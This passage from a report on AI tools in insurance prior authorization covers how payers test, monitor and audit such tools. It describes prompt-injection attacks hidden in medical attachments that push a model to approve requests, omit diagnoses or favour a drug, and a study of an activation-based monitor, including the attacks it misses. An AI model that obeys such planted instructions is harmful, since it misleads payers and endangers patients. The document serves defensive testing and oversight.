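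Storage is a minor obstacle. Forty pages of notes contain about 120 kilobytes of text, so an insurer with a million such requests a month would need about 120 gigabytes a month, or 13 terabytes over nine years, plus the page images. Security is a bigger problem, since every saved input is another copy of someone's medical record. The insurer can reduce that risk by storing the text once and referring to it in the log by its hash.

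An insurer that says physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth and Humana both do, needs a log of their reviews more than the plaintiffs do. Without one, it has to rely on physicians' memories of files they signed years earlier, while the plaintiffs point to the targets and the denial rates. Some insurers may still conclude that keeping fewer records is safer, because a log of one-minute reviews would help a plaintiff. But an insurer is better off discovering such reviews in an internal audit, when it can still hire more reviewers and reopen the denials.

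## Testing the system and monitoring it in use

An internal audit finds reviews that took only a minute after they have already affected patients. A payer can find many weaknesses sooner by sending invented files through the system before launch. It has to keep checking after launch because the files, the model and the staff all change.

### Tests before launch

Testers need written permission from the payer and from any supplier whose software they will test. They should use invented patients and a separate copy of the system, so that no test exposes a real record or triggers a payment. The payer should settle the terms of testing in the supplier's contract. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, told state regulators in August that testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to get from suppliers. His talk is in the National Association of Insurance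 Commissioners' meeting papers (NAIC, 2026).

Published benchmarks are a good place to start. MPIB, the medical benchmark from Lee and colleagues, includes harmless questions, so it can detect a model that resists attacks only by refusing everything. But small differences between two suppliers' scores mean little, because a second language model that graded the same answers to document attacks disagreed with the original grader about severe harm in more than a fifth of cases. The benchmark's training and test portions also contain the same families of attack, so a supplier that tuned its model on the training portion could score well on the test portion without resisting new kinds of attack.

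The questions in MPIB are clinical, so a payer also needs test files that look like the requests it receives. The most informative files come in pairs that differ in one detail that shouldn't affect coverage, such as the typeface, the order of the documents, the patient's surname or the length of the surgeon's letter. Suppose testers run 500 pairs in which only the letter's length differs. The recommendation changes in 30 pairs, and in 26 of those the file with the longer letter gets the more favorable recommendation. If length had no effect, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The testers should also submit identical copies of some files, because a language model can give different answers to the same file.

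Pairs like these test for both failures. If longer letters win approvals, dishonest providers can exploit that, and if a poor scan or a foreign surname leads to denials, patients suffer. A pair that tests for prompt injection has an added instruction in only one copy. Some pairs should differ in a fact that does matter, such as 60% pain relief in one file and 20% in the other, because a system that ignored the documents would pass all the other tests.

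The payer also needs to know whether the system agrees with independent clinicians who read the original files. Overall agreement can be misleading because most requests should be approved. Suppose a panel of these clinicians would approve 930 of 1,000 requests and deny 70, and the system agrees with it on 950. If 10 of the 50 disagreements are wrong denials and 40 are wrong approvals, the system has approved 40 of the 70 requests it should have denied. The payer should therefore report the two kinds of error separately and add extra files to the test that the panel would deny. It shouldn't use its own past decisions as the correct answers. Mello and colleagues warn that tools trained on an insurer's old denials can entrench its mistakes, and a model could score well on a test based on those denials by repeating those mistakes.

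Denial notices should be tested separately. Testers can prepare 100 files that each lack one required fact and count how many notices name the right coverage condition. They can then show each notice to someone who handles a clinic's paperwork but hasn't seen the file, and ask what that person would send next. If the person can't tell, the notice has failed, even if every sentence in it is true. A few files should contain an unreadable page, which the notice should describe as unreadable rather than missing.

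### What a pass would show

A pass shows that one version of the system, with its particular filters and settings, handled the kinds of files in the test. Even for those kinds of files, if none of 300 injected files changes a recommendation, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass 300 independent tests about one time in 20. Three hundred variations on one invented patient would be even weaker evidence.

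Passing a test wouldn't show that the system resists an attacker who studies its answers and tries again, or a kind of attack that the test didn't include. Lee and colleagues say that MPIB is not an end-to-end security evaluation, so a payer should run its own tests of the whole process, from the fax software to the printed notice.

Passing the test would not show that the system detects fabricated records, either. Testers should include a few false trial reports to find out whether checks against the payer's claims data or reviews by its clinicians catch them.

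### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose a detector catches 90% of files with hidden instructions and wrongly flags 1% of clean files. How often its flags are right depends on how common hidden instructions are:

share of flags that are right = (90% × share with instructions) ÷ (90% × share with instructions + 1% × share without)

For 100,000 attachments, the formula gives these results:

| Files with hidden instructions | Caught | Missed | Clean files flagged | Flags that are right |
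|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |

About 1% of résumés in the hiring study contained hidden text, but few of those contained instructions, so the second row is probably closer to what a payer would see. If the detector caught all 100 files in that row, the share of correct flags would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of clean files would raise it to 47%. Payers comparing detectors should therefore first check how many of their own ordinary faxes each one flags.

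False alarms also accumulate for honest clinics. A clinic that sends 300 clean attachments a year can expect about three flags and has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Twelve flags would be unusual, but a failing scanner could explain them.

A flag is much more convincing if a second check confirms it and the two checks err independently. With the same error rates and 0.1% of files affected, a file that both checks flag has an 89% chance of containing a hidden instruction. But two programs that rely on the same text-recognition software will often make the same mistake, so it is better for a person to do the second check by looking at the original page.

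Even a correct flag doesn't show who added the instruction or whether the doctor knew about it, so it should start an inquiry and not count as proof of fraud. It is also not a medical reason to deny care.

### What to watch once the system is running

After launch, a payer can watch for changes like those in this table. All the figures are invented.

| What to compare | Possible warning | Innocent explanation to check |
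|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals with clinicians' own decisions | Clinicians would have denied 12 of 300 | These were close cases on which clinicians also disagree |
| Approval rates by provider, uploader and document source | A clinic's rate rises from 70% to 95% after it changes billing company | The new company sends complete files |
| Denials and reversals by service | Stimulator denials rise from 20% to 45% | The coverage rule changed |
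| Denials and reversals by patient group | Patients whose records arrive by fax get twice as many denials | They ask for different services |
| Decisions before and after a model update | The new version reverses 6% of recommendations | It is correcting old errors |

The random audit in the first row suggests that 4% of automatic approvals are wrong, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%. This is a useful measure of ordinary error, but a random sample will usually miss most of a small number of manipulated files, as the earlier calculation on approvals showed. Comparisons by provider and document source are a better way to look for these files, because the same person or billing company may send many of them.

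Overall rates can hide a serious problem in one service. Suppose a payer receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them for stimulators, and denies 700 in total. If stimulator denials rise from 20 to 45 and other denials don't change, the overall denial rate rises only from 7% to 7.25%. Mello and colleagues recommend that insurers look beyond decision speed and overall denial rates by checking for bias, comparing the model's training data with the patients they cover, and collecting staff reports of invented output. A payer should compare patient groups within the same service, since otherwise a difference may only reflect what each group requested.

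Reversals come weeks or months after the denials, so tracking them reveals problems late. A sudden rise in requests for missing documents, or in clinics' complaints that they already sent the documents, may show sooner that the system is misreading files.

Before a model update goes live, the payer can run the old and new versions side by side. Suppose each approves 930 of the same 1,000 requests, but they disagree on 60, with 30 changing in each direction. Because the approval rates match, only a case-by-case comparison would reveal the change. Clinicians should read all 60 files. The payer should also repeat its injection tests, because a version that reads scans better may be worse at resisting instructions planted in documents.

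Changes to the model's instructions, tools or permissions require the same tests. Imsirovic cited an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute in which models, without retraining, performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when testers gave them ten times as much computing power. He argued that approving a model may not be the same as approving the way a company uses it. He advised deciding in advance which changes require a new review, and considered a dashboard that never leads to action weak evidence of control.

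### Reading a model's internal state

All these measures examine a model's inputs or outputs. In *What the model knows but does not say* (November 2026), Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues tested whether signs of manipulation appear inside a medical model even when its answer looks normal.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The team used a published tool that turns these numbers into short descriptions in ordinary words. The tool's developers trained it together with a second model that rebuilt the numbers from the description alone, so the training rewarded descriptions that preserved information.

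The main experiment used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with 50 hospital discharge summaries and 19 medical images. Each case had a clean version and versions with an injected instruction. One attack made the model leave out the patient's diagnoses, and the other made it favour a particular blood pressure drug. The team disguised each attack in two ways, as a hospital style guide and as a system command. Another model then checked either the descriptions or the answer for signs of manipulation. It did not receive the original file, so the injected text couldn't mislead it directly.

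| Attack | Found in the internal state | Found in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, text, style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Omit diagnoses, text, system command | 90% | 2% |
| Omit diagnoses, image, style guide | 95% | 21% |
| Omit diagnoses, image, system command | 79% | 32% |
| Favour a drug, text, style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Favour a drug, text, system command | 14% | 0% |
| Favour a drug, image, style guide | 95% | 53% |
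| Favour a drug, image, system command | 79% | 21% |

The omission results matter most to payers, because a dishonest provider might want a model to leave out a failed trial electrode. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of those that omitted diagnoses.

The monitor worked worst on one of the most effective attacks. The false system command in text made the model recommend the drug in all 50 cases, but the monitor caught only seven. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, it caught 98% to 100% of the omission attacks. But for the drug attack delivered as a system command, it flagged 12% of the manipulated files and 12% of the clean ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart.

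Hauke and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate on clean files as near zero. The monitor flagged Gemma's internal state in three of 138 clean runs, or about 2%. Although that rate is low for a laboratory test, it is high for a payer. If 0.1% of attachments contained instructions, fewer than one in 20 flags would be correct, even if the monitor missed nothing.

The samples were small, and the monitor's instructions listed the general types of attack in the study, so the results don't show how well it would detect other types. The physicians checked only the answers, not the descriptions of the internal state. Those descriptions may partly reflect what the tool has learned rather than what the medical model represents. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the tool writes a description for every token of the answer. Nobody has tested it against attacks designed to evade it.

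To use the method, a payer would need access to the model's activations, which suppliers of commercial models don't normally provide. The method also offers no obvious protection against fabricated records. For now, it is a promising extra check for payers that run open models themselves.

### When something goes wrong

If an auditor finds a hidden instruction in a stimulator request that the system approved last month, the payer should first preserve the original file, the text the model received, the model's output and the version numbers, and suspend routine deletion. Someone must have the authority to stop automatic approvals for that service the same day. Imsirovic told regulators to check whether companies whose AI can act by itself have such a person, logs of the AI's actions and a way to return to a safe version.

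The payer then has to find out how far the problem extends. It can search its stored files for the same hidden text, for other requests from the same uploader, and for similar approvals since the current model version went live. Clinicians should decide those cases again from the original files, without seeing the earlier recommendation.

The payer needs to tell the supplier quickly, because other payers may use the same model. Depending on the programme and the state, the payer may also have to notify a regulator, and if patient data leaked, privacy law sets further duties. Once a person has confirmed the hidden text and ruled out innocent causes, the payer should refer suspected fraud to its investigators or the responsible agency and include the unaltered original document. The referral should describe what the payer found without concluding who did it, since the doctor named on the file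 may be a victim of identity theft.

The patient may know nothing about any of this and may still need the operation. If the operation hasn't taken place, a clinician should decide the request within the normal deadline, using the visible record and, if the clinic's notes are in doubt, records from another source. Treatment already under way should continue during the investigation. Any dispute over money should be between the payer and the provider.

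Wrongful denials call for an even faster response. For example, an update might make the model skip the second column of a common form, leading the payer to deny 1,800 requests because evidence seems to be missing. Once someone notices, the payer should reopen all of them, starting with the most urgent, and tell each patient and provider that the denial may have been a mistake. Waiting for appeals would leave most of the errors in place, because patients and providers contest only about one in nine denials in private Medicare plans. Correcting the database isn't enough either, because some patients will have given up or paid for the care themselves.

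After either kind of incident, the payer should add an invented version of the case to its test files, so that a later update can't bring the problem back unnoticed.

### What outside checks ask for

State insurance regulators have drafted a shared questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. Version 5.0 of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, from September 2026, has four parts, which cover the number of AI systems an insurer has, how it governs them, its individual high-risk models, and the data those models use. The count has a separate row for utilization review and prior authorization and a column for generative models, so it would at least let regulators distinguish language models from older statistical ones.

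For each high-risk model, the insurer has to describe how it monitors the model and how it tests for accuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance, and give the date of the last test. No question covers manipulated documents or prompt injection, so an insurer could answer every question fully without ever testing the model on a false attachment.

Another gap in the draft is that insurers set their own criteria for what counts as high-risk. The definitions distinguish software that suggests a decision from software that only provides information. An insurer might say that a model that summarizes medical records only provides information and is therefore low-risk, although a summary that omits a psychological evaluation can cause a denial. An examiner should ask for the full list of models before accepting the insurer's selection of high-risk ones.

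Twelve states began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it separately. According to NAIC papers from June, most states selected between one and ten insurers, and a minority of the insurers were health insurers. The pilot is therefore a limited trial of how well the questions work for medical claims. It was due to run through September. Regulators planned to consider a final version at their national meeting in Dallas, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) dates to November 14–17.

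The questionnaire is optional for regulators, and according to its text, the governance questions create no new requirements. But states may add their own questions. They would close the largest gap by asking whether the insurer had tested the model with attachments containing false information or instructions to the model, and what the insurer changed as a result.

Mello and colleagues at Stanford propose governance measures that would go further than the questionnaire in some ways. Insurers would vet AI tools before adopting them, monitor them afterwards, and train staff to recognise common errors. Regulators would require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and with what results. These measures are needed because fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, and one large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, which the Stanford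 team considers too many to oversee meaningfully.

These are recommendations, and they don't include tests against manipulated documents either. Mello and colleagues would reserve the highest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly suggest a request doesn't qualify. That is the right priority for protecting patients from denials, but automatic approvals, which people would manipulate files to get, would receive less scrutiny.

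*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a proposal that would require this testing and a way for insurers to halt unauthorized AI actions. Repeated testing would catch problems that appear after an update, but it would reveal a weakness to manipulated files only if the tests included such files.
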